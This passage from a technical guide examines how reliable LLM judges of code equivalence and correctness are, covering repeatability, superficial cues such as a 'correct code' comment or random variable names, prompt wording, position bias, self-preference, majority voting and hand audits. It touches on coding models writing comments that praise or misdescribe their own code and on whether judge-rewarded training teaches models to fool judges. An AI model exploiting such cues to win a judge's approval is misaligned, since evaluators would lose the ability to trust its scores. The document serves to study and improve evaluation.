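If the judge had called half of the pairs equivalent in each run, the same 95% agreement would give a kappa of 0.90. The low value reflects a real problem, because of the 30 pairs that the judge called different in the first run, it called only five different again in the second. Anyone who used this judge to find broken refactorings would get a mostly new list each time.

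Ma and colleagues don't report a kappa for their equivalence judge, and their vote counts aren't enough to calculate it. Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, could be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.76, depending on how the 87 "no" votes were spread over the submissions.

Ma and colleagues report how often votes agreed for a related panel of judges that audited formal specifications written by Opus. About half of the panel's overall votes were "yes". Two votes on the same specification agreed 88% of the time, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.76. On whether the specification ruled out the original bug, 93% of votes were "yes". Agreement on that question was higher, at 94%, but kappa was lower, at 0.54. Ma and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions from kappa when more than 90% of the votes are on one side.

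This rule is sensible, but it would exclude many equivalence evaluations because nearly all their pairs are equivalent. For those evaluations, a table like the one above is more informative than either number, because it shows how often a second run confirms a verdict of "different".

### Comments, names and unused code

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested whether superficial changes to a program affect a judge's verdict. For each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), they took 200 beginners' contest problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution written by a human. They deleted all comments, then made six kinds of change that don't affect what the program does. The judge saw the problem and one program and had to say whether the program was correct. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged the Python programs correct.

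| Change to the program | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% |
| A comment that says "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% |
| A comment that an expert wrote it | 84.6% | 39.2% |
| Variable names replaced by 24 random letters | 87.3% | 44.6% |
| One added function that the program never calls | 77.7% | 32.8% |
| A comment that a beginner wrote it | 79.6% | 29.0% |
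| Comments that describe a different task | 60.5% | 17.5% |

The comment "correct code" made GPT-4o accept more of both the correct and the incorrect programs, and comments about the wrong task made it reject more of both. These two changes had the largest effects on the other models too. Llama-3.1-70B accepted 49% of the correct Python programs without the "correct code" comment and 83% with it. The average size of the effects was between 7.4 and 8.0 percentage points in all five languages.

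Random names made most of the judges more lenient, although they make code harder for people to read. Gemini 2.0 Flash became more lenient once the names had at least two letters, and longer names strengthened the effect. Unused functions had a similar effect in large numbers, with eight of them raising the share of incorrect programs Gemini accepted from 37% to 53%. Asking Gemini to write test cases before its verdict reduced the effect of the misleading comments, but random names and "correct code" still made it more lenient. Writing test cases first also lowered its accuracy on the unchanged programs from about 72% to 67%.

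These results concern correctness, and Moon and colleagues leave open whether the effects persist when the judge also sees a reference version. A reference should help, because the judge can check a renamed variable against the original instead of relying on an impression of the code. But coding models write comments that praise or misdescribe their own code, and those would appear in only one of the two versions. Deleting comments before judging takes almost no work and removes four of the six cues, and normalising local names mostly removes a fifth cue.

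Evidence from a newer judge is more encouraging. In four runs of one experiment, Ma and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 a specification for each issue and asked it to prove that its code met the specification. In each run, at most one of the 500 submissions kept the specification character for character. The others had rewrapped docstrings, renamed local variables, reordered imports or added comments, but a comparison of the logical clauses found a change in only one of the 2,000 submissions. The judge also had to decide whether the specification still had the same meaning, and it never rejected a submission for altering the specification. A judge that ignores layout, names and order should behave this way, but the submissions included almost no altered specifications, so the experiment can't show whether the judge would have noticed one.

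### When the prompt asks for an explanation or a fix

The wording of the request can affect verdicts more than the code's appearance does. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) used three prompts to ask five models whether a program met a written requirement. In the first they asked only for a yes or no, in the second also for an explanation, and in the third for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no. The table shows how often the models rejected correct programs from HumanEval, a collection of short Python problems.

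| Model | Yes or no only | With an explanation | With an explanation and a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

All five models rejected more correct programs with the longest prompt than with the shortest. The share of buggy programs that GPT-4o accepted fell only from 2.4% to zero, while its accuracy on equal numbers of correct and buggy programs fell from 86% to 63%.

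Differences between the prompts may explain why this seems to conflict with the benefits of Ugare and Chandra's certificate. The certificate made the judge trace the code before giving its verdict and back any "not equivalent" with a counterexample. Jin and Chen's longest prompt asks for the yes or no first and requests more work only after a "no", which may suggest that there is something to find. It doesn't ask for an input on which the program fails. In nearly half of the 4,190 explanations Jin and Chen collected for rejecting correct code, the model claimed that the logic was wrong, often without a checkable example. In another 14%, it added a requirement of its own.

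The study measures correctness against a description in words, which gives a judge more room to invent requirements than a reference version does. Adding "list the differences and correct them" to an equivalence prompt could still bias a judge in the same direction. Evaluators can test for this by running the same pairs with and without the extra request and counting the verdicts that change.

### The order of the answers and the notes around them

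When a judge has to choose the better of two answers, the order in which it reads them can determine its choice. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges about 500 pairs of model-written answers from each of three settings: code completion, chat and edits that a developer had requested. A developer had already chosen one answer from each pair. The judges saw every pair in both orders.

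The researchers calculated accuracy both for all pairs and for only those on which the judge made the same valid choice both times. GPT-5 scored 54% and 63% on completions, 52% and 62% on chat, and 41% and 53% on edits. The accuracy for all pairs evidently counts a changed choice as an error, since one judge scored only 19% on chat, where guessing would give 50%. If so, GPT-5 changed its choice or gave no valid answer for about 14% of the completions, 17% of the chat answers and 24% of the edits, and Llama-3.1-70B did so for more than half of the chat answers.

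Zhao and colleagues combined order swaps with notes about the answers. They defined twelve possible biases. One was position, and the other eleven were short notes in the prompt, always about or in favour of the first answer. The table shows Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's accuracy on the code-writing task and how often it repeated its choice in a second run.

| Note about the first answer | Right answer first | Right answer second | Average | Same choice twice |
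|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 44.3% | 52.6% | 58.6% |
| It has a confident, constructive tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 50.5% | 86.1% |
| It is a refined revision | 86.9% | 16.8% | 51.9% | 77.4% |
| It follows an expert handbook | 78.1% | 23.9% | 51.0% | 68.2% |
| It is extended and highly detailed | 30.4% | 72.1% | 51.2% | 65.9% |

Swapping the order of the answers shows that, when a note praises an answer's tone, this judge picks the first answer nearly every time. Someone who tested only pairs with the right answer first might therefore conclude that the note makes the judge excellent. The note also made the judge much more repeatable, while its average accuracy fell slightly.

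Most of the notes affected Qwen3-4B in the same direction, but less strongly. With the note about tone, its accuracy rose from 67.5% to 76.4% when the right answer came first and fell from 75.4% to 66.9% when the right answer came second. Zhao and colleagues also found large effects in an unspecified GPT model, but 16 of the accuracies they report for it are exactly 97.50%, even though the groups differ in size. This repetition is hard to explain if the accuracies were measured, so those results deserve less weight.

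They also counted how often each judge returned a usable answer. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B did so 99% of the time, but Qwen3-4B did so only 44% of the time. Qwen3-4B often kept writing until it hit the length limit, or solved the coding task instead of judging the answers. The accuracy figures exclude these cases. On the code-writing task, where 49% of its answers were usable, Qwen3-4B gave a usable and correct answer to only about 35% of the questions. An equivalence evaluation that drops missing verdicts has the same problem, especially if most of them come from long or difficult pairs.

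Position effects probably carry over only partly to equivalence judgments. A judge that tends to choose the first answer can do so in a preference question, but neither "equivalent" nor "different" favours one version over the other. The order could still matter if the judge assumes the first version is correct and looks for faults in the second. None of these studies swapped the versions in an equivalence prompt, so the size of the effect is unknown. The notes are easier to deal with because an equivalence judge doesn't need to know who wrote the code or how anyone rated it.

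### What majority voting can fix

Running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict reduces random errors. If each of three runs is wrong 10% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong whenever two or all three runs are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If a judge is wrong on 10% of pairs and its errors are independent across runs, taking the majority verdict of three runs lowers the error rate to 2.8%. If all three runs make the same mistakes, the error rate stays at 10% and the evaluation costs three times as much. Most judges fall somewhere in between. Suppose a judge gets 6% of the pairs wrong on every run and its other errors are independent. If a single run is wrong on 10% of the pairs, three votes lower the error rate to about 6.5%, and no number of votes can lower it below 6%. Voting raises the error rate on pairs that the judge gets wrong more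 often than right. If each run independently has a 60% chance of error, the majority of three has a 65% chance.

o4-mini's repeated verdicts suggest that many of its errors are shared. The majority was wrong on 81 of the 900 pairs, or 9%. Given that 162 pairs had mixed verdicts, the average run must have been wrong on between 9% and 15% of the pairs. Voting therefore helped by six points at most, and possibly not at all. With independent errors, the majority would have been wrong on only 2% to 6%. Leaving out the 17 pairs with wrong or doubtful labels lowers the majority's error rate to about 7%, still more than independent errors would produce.

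Using different models as voters removes some of the shared errors, but not the errors on the 24 pairs that o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash all missed. It also reduces the effect of any preference a judge has for code from its own model family.

Evaluators can also use a stricter rule than a majority vote. The table covers the judge from the invented example on 200 pairs, assuming its errors are independent.

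| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Majority of three | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| "Equivalent" only if all three runs say so | 0.73 | 0.97 |

Requiring all three runs to agree catches nearly all broken code but rejects more than a quarter of sound code. A compromise is to accept unanimous verdicts and examine split ones further, for example by running a counterexample. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the majority overruled at least 18 lone "no" votes. Checking a few dozen split cases out of 4,987 would have taken little work.

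### A judge can pass every check and still be wrong

A judge that always answers "equivalent" passes all five checks. It never changes its verdict, it accepts identical copies, and it never contradicts itself across three versions. Mistral-7B comes close to this on PolyHuman. A judge that always answers "different" fails only the self-comparison. The checks are therefore much better at detecting a judge that is too strict than one that is too lenient, although it is the lenient judge that gives evaluated models credit for broken code.

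In a less extreme example from Mittal and colleagues, two of the 13 judges were reward models, which give each answer a numerical score, so the order of the answers has no effect. These two models still agreed with developers on only 46% to 61% of the pairs, depending on the model and setting, where guessing would give 50%.

A judge that was always right would never contradict itself, but consistency doesn't establish accuracy. Measuring how often a judge wrongly calls two versions equivalent requires pairs that are known to differ. Evaluators can produce some with little effort by planting small bugs in their own reference versions and keeping the buggy versions that make a test fail.

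## Using one judge to compare several models

Evaluations usually grade several coding models at once, and it makes sense to use the same judge and prompt for all of them because some judges are stricter than others. When Khaitan and colleagues had two judges grade the same 9,022 pieces of Lean code, one judge rated 30.0% as correctly expressing the passage they were based on, and the other rated 22.7% as doing so. If each judge had graded half of the models, those graded by the stricter judge would have scored about seven percentage points lower just because of the judge.

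A single judge applies the same standard to every model. The judge's mistakes leave the ranking intact only if they are about equally common for every model.

### Equal errors shrink the differences

Let p be the share of an evaluated model's outputs that are truly equivalent to the reference version. The judge accepts a share s of these outputs. It also wrongly accepts a share 1 − c of the others, so the model's reported score is

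reported score = s·p + (1 − c)(1 − p)

Collecting the terms with p gives

reported score = (1 − c) + (s + c − 1)·p

For the judge in the invented example of 200 pairs, with s = 0.90 and c = 0.70, the reported score is 0.30 + 0.60p. A model whose true score is 80% gets 78%, and one whose true score is 60% gets 66%. The difference shrinks from 20 points to 12, but the better model still scores higher. The better of any two models will score higher if s and c are the same for both and add up to more than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, the judge accepts broken code as often as sound code, and every model gets the same score.

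Measured differences between models can shrink a lot on hard tasks. On the easiest PolyHuman problems, o4-mini accepted 83.0% of the equivalent pairs and 5.5% of the different ones, so a 10-point difference between two models would appear as 7.8 points. On the hardest problems it accepted 54.2% and 33.3%, so the same difference would appear as only 2.1 points. The number of pairs needed to distinguish a difference from chance grows with the inverse square of its size, so an evaluation on the hardest problems would need more than 20 times as many pairs with o4-mini as with a perfect judge.

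### Unequal errors can reverse the order

Suppose 70% of the code from each of models A and B is actually sound. The judge accepts 95% of the sound code from each model, but it rejects 95% of A's broken code and only 75% of B's.

| | Sound code accepted | Broken code accepted | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, truly at 70% | 0.95 × 70% = 66.5% | 0.05 × 30% = 1.5% | 68% |
| Model B, truly at 70% | 0.95 × 70% = 66.5% | 0.25 × 30% = 7.5% | 74% |
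| Model A, truly at 72% | 0.95 × 72% = 68.4% | 0.05 × 28% = 1.4% | 69.8% |

B appears to be six points better than A although they are equally good. If A's true score were 72%, it would be the better model but still rank second, and it would need a true score of 76.7% to tie with B. Adding more tasks only makes the wrong order look more certain.

For two models with the same true score p, the reported difference is

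A's score − B's score = (s_A − s_B)·p + (c_A − c_B)·(p − 1)

When nearly all outputs are sound, p is close to 1 and unequal sensitivity distorts the comparison most. At p = 0.95, a difference of 0.20 in specificity separates the models' scores by one point, while the same difference in sensitivity separates them by 19. In an evaluation of simple refactorings, the main risk is therefore that the judge rejects one model's sound code more often than another's. When many outputs are broken, it matters more if the judge wrongly accepts code as equivalent.

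A judge's error rates can differ between models because the models edit code differently. For example, model A might rewrite whole functions, while model B copies most of the original text and changes a few words. B's bugs would then be surrounded by code that matches the original, so a judge influenced by textual similarity would miss more of them. It would also accept more of B's correct code, and both effects would raise B's score.

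The CETBench results suggest how large this effect could be. After harmless edits, GPT-5.1 accepted 90.5% of the pairs that began as identical copies, but only 54.8% of those that began as two separate solutions. It caught about 93% of the broken code in both groups. Suppose one model's outputs resembled the edited copies, another's resembled the separate solutions, and 70% of each model's outputs were truly equivalent to the original code. GPT-5.1 would then accept about 65% of the first model's outputs and 41% of the second's. Most refactorings stay closer to the original than two people's contest solutions are to each other, so the real effect is probably smaller.

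Comments that praise the code could also make the errors unequal, if some models write more of them than others do.

### A judge that missed unparseable code

*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) reran an evaluation and found that the judge barely distinguished a working model from a badly damaged one. The evaluation compared Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with two checkpoints of it saved after further training. Training rewarded one checkpoint for code that passed tests and the other for code that a judge approved. In the rerun, each model wrote 128 answers to each of 421 short Python problems.

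The judge was Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger model from the same family. It read the problem, a reference solution and one answer, then replied 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. This is close to an equivalence question because the judge had a reference solution and could only accept or reject the answer.

In the original evaluation, less than 1% of each model's answers failed to parse, meaning Python couldn't run them. In the rerun, the share was still 0.4% for the base model but rose to 63.0% for the test-trained checkpoint and 66.9% for the judge-trained one. Almost all of the failures came from mismatched closing brackets, as in `for i in range(1, len(numbers))):`, which has one too many.

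The judge approved 60.6% of the judge-trained checkpoint's unparseable answers and 83.4% of those that parsed. More than half of the checkpoint's approved answers were code that can't run. For the base model, the judge approved 47.7% of the unparseable answers. The judge's specificity on unparseable code was therefore about 0.52 for the base model and 0.39 for the checkpoint, although the base model had only 216 such answers, and their faults were more varied.

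The table shows the base model's lead over the judge-trained checkpoint, in percentage points. A model solves a problem if at least one of its attempts succeeds. The middle column counts only approved answers that also parse.

| Attempts per problem | Judge | Judge and syntax check | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.01 | 56.34 | 22.32 |
| 32 | 2.15 | 37.31 | 18.15 |
| 128 | 0.71 | 30.64 | 15.91 |

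At 128 attempts, the judge's verdicts no longer show a clear difference between the models. The 95% interval for the gap between them is −1.2 to 2.6 points when measured by the judge and 12.1 to 20.0 points when measured by the tests.

The judge also ranked the two checkpoints in the opposite order from the tests. With one attempt, it gave the judge-trained checkpoint 68.1% and the test-trained one 67.5%, while the tests gave them 11.4% and 12.4%. The differences between the checkpoints are small and may well be due to chance.

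### One approval among many attempts

The scoring rule explains much of the lost difference. If a judge catches each broken answer with probability c, and its errors are independent, it catches all k broken answers to a problem with probability

c^k

If a judge has a c = 0.95 chance of rejecting each wrong program, and its errors are independent, the chance that it rejects every one is 95% for one attempt, 19% for 32 and about 0.1% for 128. A model that never wrote a working program would therefore appear to solve 81% of the problems in 32 attempts and nearly all of them in 128. A real judge's errors on the same problem are partly correlated, so the model's score would rise more slowly with the number of attempts.

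Fetanat tested the judge by adding an extra bracket to the base model's saved answers. When about 60% of the answers were damaged, the judge's score at 32 attempts fell only from 96.2% to 96.0%. When none of the answers could be parsed, it was still 91.9%, although the correct score was zero.

An equivalence evaluation can avoid this by giving each model one attempt per task, or by reporting the average share of outputs that the judge accepts. A syntax check also helps and takes very little compute. With one attempt per task, the check lowered the base model's score by 0.2 points and the judge-trained checkpoint's by 40.5 points.

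These results come from a single incident, and Fetanat could not find the cause. The files may have been corrupt or loaded incorrectly, or the settings for generating text may have been wrong. Nobody had saved the records needed to check. The incident therefore doesn't show that training with a judge's rewards teaches a model to fool judges, especially since the test-trained checkpoint had the same fault.

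The results may not carry over to newer judges either. This judge dates from 2024 and had to answer without reasoning. A smaller model from the same family, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, approved only 30.4% of the judge-trained checkpoint's unparseable answers. Between the original evaluation and the rerun, that checkpoint's score at 32 attempts fell by about 16 points with the smaller model as judge and by less than three with the larger one.

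The test results are also flawed. For 257 of the problems, the prompt didn't give the function name that the tests call, so a working answer could still fail. When Fetanat supplied the names and had the base model write new answers, its score on these problems at 128 attempts rose from 12.5% to 79.4%. The gap of 15.91 points is therefore only a rough guide to the real difference. The parsing results don't depend on function names, and they are enough to show that the judge missed most of the damage.

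### Measuring whether judges favour their own answers

Errors can also be unequal if the judge is one of the evaluated models, or closely related to one. Researchers call a judge's tendency to favour its own answers *self-preference*. They usually study it by asking a model to choose the better of two answers, one of which it wrote.

Counting how often a judge picks its own answer isn't enough, because a strong model's answer often is the better one. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, express the problem as a formula. The probability that a judge picks its own answer is

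σ(δ + b)

where δ is the difference in quality between the answers, b is the judge's bias, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A high win rate can come from either δ or b. To separate them, the researchers subtracted the win rate that a panel of three other models gave the same answers.

Comparing a judge with a panel, rather than with one other model, can change whether the judge appears to favor its own answers. The panel preferred Qwen2.5-72B's answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B 54.5% of the time. Qwen preferred its own answers 52.3% of the time, so if anything it underrated them. Compared only with Llama, which preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, Qwen would have appeared slightly biased toward its own. The panel is an imperfect standard, since it agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 comparisons.

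By this measure, small models seemed far more biased than large ones, with an excess of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 for Qwen2.5-14B, but a judge that guesses can get the same result. If the panel prefers a weak model's answers 5% of the time and that model judges at random, it will choose its own answers 50% of the time and appear to have a bias of 45 points.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with checkable answers, including Python problems with tests. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. When one of the two largest judges preferred its own answer to a code or factual question, and only one of the two answers was right, its choice was correct 81% to 89% of the time.

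On the Python problems, large judges picked their own answer in less than 40% of all comparisons, but in roughly 50% to 75% of those where their own answer was wrong and the other was right. They made this error less often when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

Even this result doesn't prove that the judge is biased towards its own work. Any wrong answer might mislead the judge on a problem it got wrong itself, because the problem is hard for it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same problem. This comparison accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference across their reruns of four earlier studies.

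The table shows some of their results on Python problems. The last column is the judge's extra preference for its own wrong program over another model's, in percentage points.

| Judge | Chance of choosing its own wrong program | Extra preference for its own |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.1% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15.3% | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.6% | 1.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 41.0% | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.7% | 9.0 |
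| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.8% | 10.3 |

Each row is based on only 45 to 107 examples, so the exact figures are uncertain, but some self-preference remains, mostly in the larger models. The same comparison on general instructions helps explain why small models had looked so biased. Qwen2.5-0.5B chose its own inferior answer 49.8% of the time, but it chose other models' inferior answers just as often. Qwen2.5-32B chose its own only 22.3% of the time, but it chose other models' inferior answers less than half as often as that.

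Newer models still seem to favor their own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers of about equal quality, meaning that their scores from two other models differed by at most a quarter of a point out of ten. They compared how often a judge picked its own answer with a baseline that excluded its answers. More capable models were often no less biased, and some were more biased. Asking judges to compare the answers on several separate qualities reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Some of the questions were everyday ones, such as how to clean a showerhead, where a judge can easily choose between two good answers based on style.

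### Self-preference with a reference version

An equivalence judge compares one output with the reference version rather than choosing between its own code and a competitor's, and its preferences in coding style should not affect the verdict. If it does favour its own outputs, it will accept more of them, both sound and broken, so s will be higher and c lower for its own model than for the others.

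None of these studies measured self-preference with an equivalence prompt for code, but *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) used a similar format, in which judges decide whether an answer meets individual criteria. On HealthBench, which tests models on health questions, judges could overrate their own answers enough to skew the scores. The bias was comparatively low for criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. Whether two versions of code do the same thing is also a factual question, so self-preference probably affects it less than a subjective choice between two answers.

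Khaitan and colleagues' judges did have a reference version. In an earlier setup, the open model gpt-oss-120b was both the judge and one of the evaluated models. If it had favoured its own Lean code, its score should have fallen relative to the others when GPT-5.6 Sol became the judge. Instead, its score for correctly expressing the passage rose by 8.4 points, and the other models' scores rose by 3.5 to 9.2. The researchers found no evidence that it had favoured itself. Both judges are OpenAI models, however, so this comparison can't reveal a bias they share.

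A judge can also inflate its own family's scores without being biased towards that family. A model that misunderstands a library function may use it wrongly when writing code and then overlook the same mistake when judging. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, studied 249 runs in which agents had submitted incorrect programs for engineering simulations. In 71 of them, the agent's checks of its own program shared an unverified assumption or an error with that program. Kimi K3, for example, misread what a material parameter meant and used the same misreading to calculate its tests' expected results.

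A judge can catch such a mistake by comparing the code with a reference version, but only if it interprets the reference correctly. Missing the mistake wouldn't count as self-preference under Roytburg and colleagues' method, because the judge would miss it in any model's code. But if models from the judge's own family make that mistake more often, the judge's specificity will be lower for them and their scores will be too high.

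### Outside judges and second opinions

One precaution is to choose a judge from a model family that isn't being evaluated. CodeThread (Patel et al.) evaluated Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5, and used DeepSeek-V4 Pro as the judge. An outside judge can't favour its own outputs, and it is less likely to share the evaluated models' misunderstandings. It may still be influenced by how similar the code is to the reference version.

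Patel and colleagues also checked whether their main result depended on using DeepSeek as the judge. They had a second outside model, Kimi K2.6, label the same 405 cases and repeated the analysis. The odds ratio for differences in input and error handling was 1.83 with DeepSeek's labels and 1.70 with Kimi's.

Both results were statistically significant, and the second is well inside the first one's 95% interval of 1.15 to 2.92. The association therefore doesn't depend on one judge's labels. The two judges may still have labelled some pairs differently, because different labels can produce similar odds ratios.

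Khaitan and colleagues had both judges grade every output that needed a judge, which allows a closer comparison.

| Question | Accepted by GPT-5.6 Sol | Accepted by gpt-oss-120b | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it match the project's own version? | 25.8% | 25.8% | 94.0% | 0.84 |
| Does it correctly express the passage? | 30.0% | 22.7% | 83.2% | 0.57 |

On the first question, the judges disagreed about roughly 540 outputs. Each judge was the stricter one in about half of these cases, so the overall acceptance rate stayed the same. On the second question, gpt-oss-120b was stricter with every model but ranked them in the same order. The higher agreement on the first question suggests that a formal reference version leaves less room for interpretation than prose.

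Hamdi and colleagues used three judges from different developers: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Each judge chose one or more labels from a list to explain why the agents' own checks had missed the errors in the 249 incorrect programs. All three chose exactly the same labels in 104 cases. The other 145 went to an adjudicator, GPT-6 Astra, which read the evidence and the judges' reasons. It was told not to simply follow the majority, and it could add labels that all three judges had left out.

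Hamdi and colleagues replaced the names of the judges and the coding models with anonymous labels before the adjudicator saw them. This stops a model's reputation from influencing the decision, but the adjudicator might still recognise a familiar style. The adjudicator also comes from the same developer as two of the six coding models. The researchers acknowledge that some of the final labels may be wrong. The judges did not affect the models' scores, though, because each program's output had already been compared with a reference program's. Keeping the judges out of the scoring is sensible when the code can be run.

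Making the outputs look more alike can also help. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same lively style, Llama-3.1-8B's apparent bias fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. With code, normalising both versions before judging removes some differences in style without the risk that a language model changes what the code does.

### What agreement between judges can't rule out

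Two judges can agree with each other however often they are wrong, just as one judge can repeat its errors from run to run. Suppose two judges from different developers both catch 95% of model A's broken code but only 75% of model B's, because both react to similarity in the same way. They could agree on every verdict, with a kappa of 1, and still rank B above A when A is better. Adding a third judge with the same weakness would make the wrong ranking look more reliable without correcting it.

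Judges share errors in practice, as o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash did on PolyHuman. In Fetanat's study, the judge-trained checkpoint solved 96.4% of the problems in 128 attempts according to the larger judge, and 84.8% according to the smaller one. Requiring answers to parse lowered the score to 66.5% with either judge.

Evaluators need the judge's error rates for each model separately to tell whether a comparison is fair. In the example with models A and B, correcting both scores with the average specificity of 0.85 would still leave B ahead. One easy check is to take outputs from each model that passed the tests and plant the same kinds of bug in them. If the judge catches 95% of the bugs in one model's code and 75% in the other's, the scores aren't comparable. Planted bugs can't show whether the judge overlooks the mistakes each model makes on its own, so evaluators also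 need to check a sample of each model's real outputs.

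## Checking the judge's verdicts by hand

In a hand audit, people read a sample of code pairs and decide whether the judge's verdicts are right. They use the results to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which evaluators can use to correct a model's score.

### The steps of an audit

1. Draw a random sample of the judge's verdicts for each evaluated model, including both "equivalent" and "different". If one verdict is rare, take more of it and record how many of each kind there were in total.
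2. Decide what the reviewers see. They need both versions of the code, the standard of equivalence from the judge's prompt, and the repository if code elsewhere could matter. They don't need to know which model wrote the code.
3. Have two people label each pair separately as equivalent, different or impossible to decide. For "different", they write down an input that shows the difference and run it if they can.
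4. Count how often the two labels disagree, then settle the disagreements.
5. Compare the final labels with the verdicts and calculate s and c for each evaluated model.
6. Publish the counts as well as the rates, including the number of undecided pairs. Leaving those out would make the judge look better, because they are probably the hardest ones.

*Take It From Here* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether coding agents can take over a project midway. Part of it asks an agent to state the client's current requirements. A judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, then decides whether each stated requirement means the same as one in a reference list, so it compares descriptions, not code. Four reviewers, working in two pairs, checked the reference list and the judge's decisions across all 44 projects. Both members of a pair assessed each of their projects separately. If they agreed,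 their answer stood, and if not, the item went through another review.

Two parts of the benchmark gave the judge the same descriptions in separate calls, so a program also searched for contradictions between the judge's labels. In one project, the judge decided in one call that an agent's description of prize payouts matched a reference requirement, and in the other that it mixed several requirements. People resolved such cases, and the program recalculated the scores. This is an easy way to find pairs on which the judge has certainly made a mistake.

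Accepting a label whenever two reviewers agree saves time, but both can make the same mistake. If they settle disagreements by discussion, the more insistent reviewer may win. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues investigated why eight older models had misjudged code, using 15 wrong acceptances and 15 wrong rejections per model. They avoided the problem with discussion by having two authors who had not labelled the cases settle the conflicts.

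### Labelling blind or confirming a verdict

In a blind audit, reviewers label each pair of versions before they see the judge's verdict. In a confirmation audit, they see the verdict first, often with the judge's reasons, and decide whether it is right. A confirmation audit is quicker, but people tend to shift their judgments towards an answer they have already seen, which psychologists call anchoring.

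*The LLM Effect* (2024) measured anchoring among experts who labelled the topics in transcripts. Working alone, they agreed with a language model's labels 43.9% of the time on average. When they saw the model's suggestions first, they agreed 71.5% of the time. Nothing else differed, so the suggestions must have caused the rise.

Part of that rise could be an improvement, because a suggestion can point out something a reader missed. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what texts reveal about their speakers, examined texts chosen mainly because people and a model had disagreed. The people's original labels were usually right but often covered only about half of the cases, and the model had caught some of the others. But anchoring is a problem for an audit even when it improves the labels, because a reviewer whose answer depends on the verdict is no longer testing it independently.

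The size of the anchoring effect varies. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found anchoring among crowdworkers on a deliberately ambiguous task and left open whether specialists would resist it better. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's emotion labels for 40 short texts and agreed with 70% to 80% of them. When they labelled without seeing the model's answers, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers showed them the labels from then on. That test was very small, and none of these studies involved code.

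Reviewers can check a "different" verdict by running the counterexample, without relying on the judge's reasons. An "equivalent" verdict has no counterexample to run, so the reasons influence reviewers more. Suppose the judge accepts the buggy word counter because "both versions remove the tags and count the words". A reviewer who looks for the removal will find a call to `strip_tags` in both versions, and may not notice that the buggy version's last line counts the words in `text`. A wrong "equivalent" verdict often comes from a line the judge overlooked, and the judge's reasons won't direct the reviewer to that line.

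In *WhoSaidIt*, annotators committed to a label before they saw the model's answer, and an expert then decided the disagreements. A similar compromise would work for code. Reviewers could record one label before seeing the judge's verdict and another afterwards. The first labels would give an error rate free of anchoring. The changes would show how much the judge's reasons influenced reviewers, and whether a concrete input or just a confident explanation changed their minds.

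If there is no time for blind labelling, evaluators can test the reviewers by mixing in code pairs whose correct answer is known, each shown with a wrong verdict. If reviewers confirm 5 of 20 such verdicts, the audit is probably missing about a quarter of the judge's errors.

### CodeThread's audit

Patel and colleagues ran a confirmation audit of the ten-label judge in CodeThread. They drew 50 verdicts from 29 repositories, covering all four coding models and all four benchmarks. The main result depended on the three labels for changed input or error handling, and the judge had chosen one of these in 28 of the 50 verdicts. They oversampled rare labels so that every label appeared, and left out pairs that they used as examples in the paper. The median combined length of the two patches in a pair was 109 lines.

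The auditor saw both versions of the code, along with the judge's label and reasoning, and used the criteria in the judge's prompt to decide whether the label was right. Patel and colleagues explain that labelling from scratch often requires knowledge of the repository, such as whether an attribute can ever be false, and that this knowledge is hard to acquire for 29 repositories. They therefore call their results confirmation rates and don't present them as independent labels.

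Showing a reviewer the judge's reasoning doesn't solve this difficulty. The judge had only the restored functions and any other edits, so a claim in its reasoning that an attribute could never be false would also be a guess. Access to the repository would help the reviewer more.

| Result of the audit | Verdicts |
|---|---|
| The auditor confirmed the exact label | 41 |
| The label changed, but not whether it concerned input or error handling | 7 |
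| Changed from input or error handling to something else | 2 |
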